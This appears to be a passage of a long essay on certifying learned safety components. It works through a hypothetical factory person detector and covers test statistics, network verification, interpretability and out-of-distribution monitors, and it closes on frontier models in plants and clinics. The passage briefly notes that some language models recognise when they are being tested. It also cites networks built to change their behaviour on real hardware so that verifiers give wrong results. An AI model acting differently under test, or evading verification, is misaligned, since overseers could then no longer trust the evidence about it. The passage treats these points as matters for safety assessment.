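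Another safeguard is to keep checking the safety case after launch. UL 4600 covers safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the case. For the person detector, one indicator could be how often the gate opens. The case is based on one entry in ten years, so a second entry in the same month would suggest that workers had begun to rely on the detector. The developer would then have to revise the case before anyone was hurt, whereas a crash count would reveal the false assumption only after harm had occurred.

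Regulators can't yet monitor driverless cars this well. American companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Its competitor Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Outsiders still can't tell how often Cruise's cars crashed per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company by comparing types of crash instead of rates, but this method can't show whether a fleet crashes too often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, and consider their own method of reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets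 grow.

Staged deployment limits the damage if the safety case is wrong. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, when it opened the service to the public, and 20.9 million there in 2024. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The first passengers and pedestrians still had to rely on Waymo's safety case, but there were few of them, and the company could use the results from each stage to guide the next.

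A factory could introduce the person detector in a similar way, first running it behind a fence and comparing its output with the gate records, then removing the fence from a few machines. Evidence would accumulate much more slowly, though. The taxis drive millions of miles a week, whereas a thousand machines, each entered once every ten years, would produce only about 100 entries a year. The developer would have to rely on the safety case and staged tests for far longer than Waymo did.

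## Whether testing can show the failure rates claimed

Until the person detector has an operating record, staged entries are the most direct evidence of how often it misses someone. Engineers can calculate how many entries they need to support a claimed failure rate. Some SIL 2 functions need a few thousand tests, while others need thousands of years of operation. The calculation assumes stable conditions, which are harder to guarantee for a learned component than for a simple switch.

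### The rule for failure-free tests

Suppose that a function fails on a fraction p of demands. It handles any one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, it gets through 10 demands about 90% of the time but through 300 only about 5% of the time. So if testers see 300 successes and no failures, either p is below 0.01 or they have seen something that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Engineers call this 95% confidence that p is below 0.01. For any confidence level C,

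(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p at 95% confidence and 4.6 ÷ p at 99%.

IEC uses this rule in Part 7 of IEC 61508 for existing software with a long operating history. It asks for 300 runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, where the formula gives 299. For 1 in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence it asks for 690,000 runs, and the formula gives about 690,800. An annex lists what each SIL requires at 95% confidence, calculated for the strong end of the level:

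| SIL | Low demand: failure-free demands | High or continuous demand: failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

The person detector's function is allowed to fail on at most 0.002 of demands. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 1,500 failure-free entries, or 25 hours at one staged entry a minute. The network's own share of the limit is 0.001, and showing that it meets this takes about 3,000 failure-free entries, or 50 hours.

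To be likely to pass, the detector has to be much better than the claim. If its true miss rate were 0.001, half the permitted 0.002, it would complete 1,500 entries without a miss only 22% of the time. At 0.0001, it would pass 86% of the time. The developers could instead plan from the start to allow one miss, which raises the number of entries needed to about 2,370.

Hourly targets are much harder to test. The strict end of SIL 2 allows one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Testing a function against that limit takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years on one unit. A thousand units could accumulate those hours in 3.4 years, but by then the product would already be in wide use.

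The demand rate can make the same detector easy or almost impossible to test. If people entered the danger zone once a day, the tolerable injury rate of 0.0002 a year would allow the detector to miss only about one entry in 1.8 million (0.0002 ÷ 365). The developers would need to stage 5.5 million entries, which would take ten years at one a minute.

The amount of testing required therefore does not by itself explain why the restriction begins at SIL 2. For rarely used functions, testing can readily show SIL 2, and even the 30,000 demands needed for SIL 3 would take only three weeks at one a minute. For functions that work continuously, one unit would have to run for over 300 years to show even SIL 1. The AI row in Table A.2 does not distinguish between these two kinds of function.

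### Failure rates beyond any test

The general argument about the limits of testing is older than the dispute over neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The figure is not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure. But it is far beyond what anyone can test before the aircraft enters service. If engineers know only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, then

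chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has even odds of another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of another billion.

Finding and fixing faults does not make the claimed failure rates testable, because the faults that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total test time was 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures the ratio was 70, so each further improvement took proportionally longer.

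Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that testing for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight would take an expected 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. A system that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that handles an input a month needs 16 days. The person detector is like the systems with infrequent inputs. It can process stored images that quickly, but someone has to collect the images and know the right answer for each. Butler and Finelli warn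 that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Waymo's taxis have now driven almost 275 million miles, though with many versions of the software. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are so much more common that a few million miles without one would be enough to compare injury rates.

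The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass operation. Regulators can see afterwards that most airliner types were safe, but when they certify a new type they have to judge whether it will be one of the exceptions.

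### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers usually know more about a system than its number of failure-free hours, and Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge. Before testing, they assign a probability to each possible failure rate. They then revise this assignment, called the prior, using the test results. But a complete prior contains far more detail than anyone really knows, so engineers have to invent some of it. When tests produce few or no failures, the invented detail can determine the result.

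Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε, and a lowest rate that current technology could achieve. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If no failures occur, this prior puts all the remaining doubt just above the claimed limit p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For small rates, the number of failure-free tests is then approximately

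n = [ln(C ÷ (1 − C)) − ln(θ ÷ (1 − θ))] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND example, with the goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet this goal can claim they are as safe as human drivers after 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

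Suppose the goal for the person detector is a miss rate of 0.0002, a tenth of the permitted 0.002. With 90% prior confidence that the detector meets this goal, about 415 failure-free entries are enough; with 10%, about 2,850 are needed. Both numbers are practical, but the assessor must be able to defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The person detector has no such subsystem because it is the safety function. Its prior would have to come from simulation, the care taken with the data, or some understanding of what the network has learned, all of which are open to dispute.

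With this kind of prior, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim of a failure rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower one. The method can also require far more testing after failures than the RAND calculation does. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the confident assessor would need about 79 billion miles rather than 5 billion.

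### When 1,500 tests count as 30

All these figures depend on conditions that IEC lists in the same annex. The tests must be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, their mix must match real use, and the testers must detect every failure. Operating experience from other sites counts only if it comes from an identical version of the software.

Test entries can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the developers stage their 1,500 entries by having 30 people each walk in 50 times, in the same clothes and under the same lights. The frozen network receives almost the same images each time, so it will probably detect a given person on all 50 entries or on none. The developers then have closer to 30 independent tests than 1,500. Thirty successes show, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 10%, which is 50 times the target.

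Statisticians can allow for some dependence between test results. Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model in which the chance of a failure can differ after a previous failure, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. But mere doubt about independence can eventually undo the benefit of more testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that conservative confidence first rises with the number of failure-free results and then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean that the system is good, but it may also mean that conditions have stayed easy, as they might in a factory with good lighting all summer.

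A test mix that differs from the demand profile is harder to notice. Imagine that 1% of the people who really enter the zone wear rain capes and that the detector misses 30% of them. Its overall miss rate is then at least 0.003, above the permitted 0.002. If nobody wears a cape in the staged tests, the detector may still pass all 1,500. With capes in the right proportion, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing. The developers could fix this by staging extra entries with capes and weighting the results, but only if they think of capes. (Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested, which separates tests from real use in another way.)

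Engineers can avoid this problem for simple safety functions by spreading tests evenly over all possible inputs. In IEC's example, a shutdown depends on two measured values, and about 10,000 tests cover all combinations at intervals of 1% of each measuring range. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Covering an image of 10 by 10 grey pixels, even at intervals of 10%, would take 10¹⁰⁰ tests, so for a camera, developers can only sample from the situations they expect.

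In service, a miss that injures nobody may not appear in the detector's log, and a log can record an error without showing whether it was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad find that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative. In one of their cases, an analysis that ignores the types of failure suggests that confidence will recover after a single error, but recovery takes about a thousand times as many further successes when the analysis distinguishes them.

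Retraining violates the condition that the system has not changed. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much earlier evidence still counts after such a change, using their confident assessor and a first version that has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

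For a frozen detector, new uniforms or lighting in the same factory can have much the same effect. Conventional software has to meet the same statistical conditions, but a motor's thermal cut-out compares one temperature with a limit, so a change in uniform colour doesn't affect it.

Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanged system is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. If a developer has too little evidence for a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too strong, so the calculation is better for rejecting claims than for proving them.

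### Does conventional software meet the same standard?

Supporters of learned components can fairly ask why developers of conventional software may rely on the recommended techniques instead of these tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence that these techniques improve the chances of success. They called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what following the techniques for a SIL shows about the finished system.

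A good record with a development method is also weaker evidence than it looks. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. Someone who started with no opinion about it should expect the next project to succeed with probability

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes, this is 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%, even if all the projects were alike. A detector that had passed 1,500 independent and representative tests would have more direct evidence for its failure rate than conventional software usually has.

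Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to make this an explicit objective. Developers who could quantify it but only follow the standard may then miss opportunities to reduce risk.

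There is a good reply to the fairness objection, and it comes from the same critics. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice aims to avoid and remove faults altogether. It is therefore evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. This can still support a numerical claim, since

chance of failure on demand = chance that the program has a fault × chance that a faulty program fails on a demand

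If an assessor is 99% sure that a short program has no dangerous fault, and believes that a faulty one would fail on at most one demand in ten, the probability that the program fails on a given demand is at most 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A fault-free program also remains fault-free when the mix of demands changes.

This reasoning does not work for the person detector. Its developers expect it to miss someone occasionally, so the chance that it has a "fault" is close to 1, and the claim depends entirely on how often it fails. Careful data collection should make misses rarer, but to measure how rare they are, the developers need tests that represent the real demand profile.

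The reply works best for small programs. Few people would be 99% sure that a large air traffic control system had no dangerous faults, so the objection still applies to systems of that size. Even for small programs, the 99% is largely a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program turns out to be false. The two technologies do differ, and this justifies asking for more test evidence from learned components, but it doesn't justify accepting conventional software without any test evidence.

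### Giving the network a share of the failure budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband of the rail company Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland argue that an AI system with a safety function needs a SIL like any other system. Their reason is that engineers set the SIL by treating the control system as a black box and considering what happens if it fails. They conclude that only the method of showing that the system meets its SIL has to change.

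They propose to count the model's errors against the budget for random failures, which normally covers only hardware. In their example, a program sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, after learning the average and spread of each group from samples. The function has to meet SIL 1, so its PFD may be at most 0.1. Hardware gets 0.05 and the AI gets the other 0.05. The AI's share has to cover α, the chance of a dangerous wrong answer, and also γ, the chance that an estimate from the samples lies outside its confidence limits. Two estimates matter, so

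0.05 = α + 2γ

which they satisfy with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

The word "random" is questionable here, because a frozen detector's misses are systematic failures under IEC 61508. But it is sensible to give the network an explicit share of the 0.002, because a developer could otherwise allocate all of it to the relay and camera and assume that the network never errs.

The proposal also increases the number of tests the developers need, because it counts statistical doubt against the budget. A 95% confidence level leaves a doubt of 0.05, which is 50 times the network's entire share of 0.001. For failure-free testing, which involves only one estimate, the same accounting might allow 0.0009 for misses and 0.0001 for doubt. The developers would then need about 10,200 failure-free entries instead of 3,000. At one a minute, this would take a week of continuous testing, which is still feasible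 for a function that acts once in ten years.

Braband and Schäbe are more pessimistic about relying on operating hours. They cite requirements of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4 (IEC's table gives ten times as many for SIL 4), and say that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. In their view, the AI needs an extensive assessment unless its errors have no critical consequences or a simpler conventional system with the required SIL contains it by checking its decisions and blocking the dangerous ones.

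They conclude that assessors otherwise have to analyse the model itself. To show how far the field was from being able to do this, they set a deliberately small problem. A developer receives points on a flat surface, each belonging to one of two groups, without knowing what process produced them. The developer may choose any learning method and has some control over the number of points. The developer must then make a safety argument for the resulting classifier under a standard such as IEC 61508, using only assumptions that can be checked in practice. Classifying camera images is the same problem with millions of dimensions instead of two.

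## Whether a trained network can be verified from the inside

An assessor who could analyse the trained network itself would depend less on staged entries, and might recover some of what code review and traceability provide for conventional software. Researchers approach this in two ways. Formal verification treats the network as a long formula and proves statements about its outputs. Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of the network represent.

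### How a proof works

In formal verification, a property consists of a region of inputs and a set of permitted outputs. It holds if every input in the region gives a permitted output. A program called a verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, and either finds one (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Unlike a test, which checks a single input, a proof covers the whole region.

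Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Suppose that a network has one input x, two such units a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. The quickest method, interval bounds, passes the whole range through the network at once. Both a and b must lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This isn't enough for a proof, because the calculation ignores that a and b can't both be 1. The verifier therefore splits the problem:

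- If x is between 0 and 1, then b = 0 and y = a, which is at most 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, then a = 0 and y = b, which is at most 1.

In both cases y stays below 1.5, so the property holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the verifier would have found the counterexample x = 1.

Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can still finish because tight bounds often show that a unit has only one possible state within the region and needs no splitting.

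### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers stored the right advice for each situation in a table of over two gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

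In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. They took almost eight hours to prove that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. They proved another property for 41 networks after more than four days of computing, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. The verifier also found an input for which one network disagreed with the table, a fault that retraining was meant to fix. A further property failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the property.

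ACAS Xu is a favourable case because engineers can state its properties in terms of distances, angles and speeds, and can look up the right answer in the table, neither of which they can do for a network that takes camera images as input.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verification has become much faster since then. Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, which grew from 16 main sets of problems in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 24 in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Three tools settled all the ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each.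 The best results on some of the sets were:

| Network | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The advice is right in stated encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | The controller keeps the drone stable | 80 of 80 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them do not alter the answer | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified object detector | Small changes leave at least one correct detection | 66 of 72 |
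| Traffic-sign classifiers | Small changes do not alter the answer | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

The object detector is closest to the person detector. Its property would even suit a machine guard, since one correct detection is enough to stop the machine. But its images measure only 52 by 52 pixels, and the developers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network.

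Size alone is no longer a barrier, as the 138-million-parameter network shows, but the input regions being verified are tiny. In another set of problems, the verifier had to show that a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves by a distance such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A stricter measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under every permitted change. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make such proofs possible. On small pictures of ten kinds of object, one network classified 84% of unchanged images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57% of unchanged images correctly and had a certified accuracy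 of 35%. The person detector may miss only 0.1% of entries. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large.

### Errors in the proofs

An assessor would also have to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and the fourth-place tool made 94. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, made none.

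Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. One tool reported proofs for all 200 properties of two small image networks, while the next best reported 123. The set's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the results do not show whether the other 77 proofs are right. The organisers eventually want every tool to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

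A correct proof about a network may not hold for the version that runs in the factory, because verifiers usually treat the network as exact mathematics, while the factory computer rounds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested gave wrong results for these networks. A developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but the result means a proof should cover the network as it runs on the machine, much as aviation engineers have to check a model again after converting it for the aircraft.

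### The property nobody can write down

Even if all these problems were solved and a verifier could handle the full-size person detector, developers could not prove that it detects every person who enters the zone without first defining the set of all images that contain a person. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying perception with simulators, explains that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, let alone one that allows for weather, lighting and camera angle. The proof therefore fails for the same reason as the V-model, because both need a specification that does not exist.

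Proofs about small pixel changes avoid the problem by starting from a photograph that someone has already labelled. If the detector finds the person in that photograph, the verifier can prove that it also finds them in every nearly identical one. But the proofs for the certified networks cover changes of at most 8 levels per pixel, and when a person in dark trousers takes one step across a pale floor, many pixels change by 100 levels or more. Proofs based on photographs of people without rain capes would also not cover someone wearing one. Proofs for 3,000 photographs would cover 3,000 tiny sets of nearly identical images, and testing would have to cover the rest.

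Researchers have proposed several ways to widen the regions, one of which is to define them by a description of the scene instead of by pixels. *Generate and Verify* (2020) puts an image generator in front of the perception network and verifies the two together. For the person detector, the region could then be "a person of any height from 1.5 to 2 metres, anywhere in the zone", and a counterexample would be a picture an engineer could look at. The proof would hold only for images the generator can produce, so if the generator cannot draw rain capes, the proof would not cover people wearing them.

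Another proposal is to let a second network define a concept such as "person". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a specification network and suggests that regulators might supply such networks as references. A developer could then try to prove that the detector reports a person whenever the reference network does. This would give every manufacturer the same target, but the reference network has no complete specification either, and the proof would not cover anyone it misses.

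The third option is to change the requirement. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) gives the example of detecting every obstacle at least 10 centimetres high, which engineers can define and check using geometry. This again replaces recognising people with detecting objects, and it has the same drawback for a robot that shares a floor with carts and boxes.

For the person detector, the position is roughly this:

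| Property | Provable? |
|---|---|
| The detection score always lies between 0 and 1 | Yes, for every possible image |
| A change of one brightness level per pixel does not hide the person in a given photograph | Often, for small detectors |
| The detector finds every person that a particular image generator can draw in the zone | In principle, for those images only |
| A retrained version detects a person wherever the old one did, within a stated region | In principle, for small regions |
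| The detector finds every person who enters | No, because "person" has no formal definition |
| The detector misses at most one entry in 1,000 | No, because the rate also depends on who enters and in what conditions |

The last row would remain for a fallible detector even if someone found a perfect definition of "person", because the detector's parameters contain no information about how often people will wear rain capes in a particular factory.

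### What interpretability can show an assessor

Interpretability could help a reviewer answer the kind of question they would ask about ordinary code, such as whether the detector relies on yellow helmets. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that links a network's components to concepts, relevant training images and the network's predictions. An assessor could search for "helmet", see which components respond to helmets, and look at the training images linked to them. The tool can also compare what the network has learned with a list of concepts engineers expect it to use.

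This is the nearest existing substitute for traceability. Under ISO/PAS 8800, an assessor can trace a group of images to a hazard but cannot continue the trace to the parameters, and a tool of this kind provides part of that connection. The connection is weaker than in conventional software, where a programmer writes a line of code to meet a requirement. The tool labels a component after training, and the label may be incomplete. For example, a component that responds to helmets might also respond to yellow buckets.

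Finding a concept in a network does not prove that the network uses it. The assessor would have to test this, for example by switching off the components that represent helmets and counting how many more people the detector misses. If the number of misses hardly changes, the detector probably does not depend on helmets. If it rises sharply, the detector probably does, and the developers know to add training images of people without them.

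Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, mainly language models. They consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the important failures that behavioural tests miss. They propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms and warn that a partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. One known problem with sparse autoencoders, a popular way of extracting concepts from a network, is that the features can change when researchers repeat the procedure from a different random start. Two assessors could therefore examine the same detector and report different concepts.

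Interpretability is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Evidence that a person detector relies on helmets is a good reason to reject it. If the detector instead responds to heads, torsos and legs, that is encouraging, but it does not show whether the detector will detect a person whose legs are hidden.

### Whether standards accept this evidence

Some of the documents already allow for verification from the inside. EASA has explainability objectives, and the FAA asks how much a small change in the input changes the output, which a robustness proof can establish. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a learned model can belong in class I if engineers have analysed and verified its parameters. A safety case can in principle contain any relevant evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a research proposal, lists interpretability analyses and formal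 proofs as one category of evidence.

But no functional-safety standard appears to specify how much such evidence counts towards a SIL. An assessor who receives 3,000 robustness proofs and a concept audit has no agreed way to decide whether they justify SIL 2, SIL 1 or no SIL at all.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

If developers cannot prove that the detector will find everyone, they can try to recognise the images on which it is likely to fail. Out-of-distribution detection does this by comparing each new image with the training data. If the image is too unfamiliar, the machine stops.

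A common way to score these monitors, described in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), is to set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the anomalies and then count the false alarms. The score thus allows the monitor to miss 5% of anomalies. This can be acceptable if anomalies are rare. In the earlier example, 1% of people wear rain capes and the detector misses 30% of them, which adds 0.003 to the miss rate. If a monitor caught 95% of the capes, regardless of which ones the detector missed,

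remaining misses = 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.00015

This would fit within the network's share of 0.001. However, the 95% applies to the anomalies in the test, and nobody knows the figure for anomalies the developers have not thought of.

Many misses also occur on familiar images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors on a widely used person detector and a public collection of everyday photographs. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With each of three standard out-of-distribution methods as the monitor, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The methods hardly helped because a partly hidden person is hard to detect but not unusual.

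The researchers then trained a monitor specifically to predict misses, by comparing the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision network. This raised the share of people detected in images the monitor accepted as safe to 84.5%, so the detector still missed about 15% of them. On unfamiliar material such as drawings, tattoos and bad weather, the share averaged only 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. The photographs include many small or crowded people, so a fixed camera in a factory should do much better.

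At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a monitor checking 30 camera images a second would raise 1.5 false alarms a second. A factory would need a much lower rate, and the monitor would then catch fewer misses. If the monitor itself consists of trained networks and the safety claim depends on it, the developer also has to justify another learned component at SIL 2, as described under containment.

### What would be enough for SIL 2

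Supporters of the restriction would probably accept a network like those in ACAS Xu before a person detector. They could ask for a complete specification, proofs that cover all of it (the ten ACAS Xu properties cover only some encounters), an independent check of those proofs, and evidence that they hold for the version installed on the machine. A developer could plausibly provide all this for a small network with a few physical inputs. No complete specification is available for the person detector, so better verifiers would not persuade supporters to accept it.

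Engineers who prefer containment do not need to prove anything about a learned controller as long as the safety claim rests on a conventional monitor. Verification can still help them, because a controller that provably stays within certain limits places fewer demands on the monitor. They would not claim SIL 2 for the person detector based on an out-of-distribution monitor, because that monitor is usually learned or statistical itself.

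Those who favour admission would combine several kinds of evidence, with staged entries as the core. The conservative Bayesian calculation gives a rough idea of how much the other kinds add. If internal analysis could justify raising an assessor's prior confidence in the detector from 10% to 90%, the assessor would need around 2,400 fewer staged entries, or 40 hours less testing at one entry a minute. This is a modest saving for a function that acts once in ten years. Counterexamples and concept audits are more useful for showing the developers which entries to stage.

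Supporters of the whole-system view would use the same evidence to support a single claim in the safety case, that the network misses at most one entry in 1,000, and would ask what happens if that claim is wrong. If the evidence convincingly supports only a limit of one miss in 50, they would fit the locked gate and give the network an easier target instead of waiting for better verification tools.

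## Frontier models in critical domains: what they do there and how they fail

Unlike the person detector, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) have no fixed task. The same model can answer an operator's question, write a program for a controller, or work on a computer by itself for hours. The harm an error can do depends on whether a person weighs the output as advice, checks it as a draft, or doesn't see it before it takes effect.

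### Advice, drafting and action without approval

In industrial plants, frontier models mostly run at some distance from the machinery. The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies uses the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's computers in levels from sensors and valves (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Large language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Levels 0 to 3 typically use smaller predictive models, for instance to forecast when a machine will need maintenance. Some modern level 1 controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks that include keeping equipment in a known safe state. The learned components closest to safety functions are therefore more like the person detector than a large language model.

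In some uses, the model only gives advice. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would test a generative AI program that reads outage reports for its staff. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked some clinicians' decisions and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. The clinicians could ignore the warnings, so a wrong warning did no harm unless someone acted on it.

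Other tools draft code or text. Siemens sells an Industrial Copilot that writes programs for factory controllers from an engineer's description. Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2025 that it would use a Microsoft tool to draft engineering and safety reports for nuclear licence applications. A draft is easier to check than a trained network because an engineer can read it. The danger is that reviewers become careless with drafts that are usually right. ISO/IEC TR 5469 puts a drafting tool at usage level B1 if it helps to develop a safety function that makes automatic decisions.

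AI systems are starting to act without human approval in narrow areas. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's approval, after doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If all 250 are correct, the rule for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, which is six times the rate allowed for the person detector's function. In industry, CISA mentions systems that defend plant and office networks autonomously and run at the business levels.

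### What the agencies advise for industrial control

In their guidance, the agencies use "safety" only to mean functional safety. They write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false information. The advice has no exception for SIL 1, so it is broader than the AI row in IEC 61508. But it is voluntary, whereas a developer who wants a certificate has to justify using a technique graded NR (not recommended).

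For other uses, the agencies recommend that plant operators limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They prefer that operators send data out to the AI system rather than give it permanent access to the plant network, which an attacker could exploit. In the agencies' worked example, a model with read-only access recommends when to maintain equipment. A wrong forecast could lead staff to replace a part too early, but the model cannot operate the equipment itself.

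The agencies also describe the weaknesses of human oversight. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant manually, and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. False alarms distract them. When AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Tools that explain a model's decisions might help, but the agencies say it is an open question whether they would be adequate for industrial plants.

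### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

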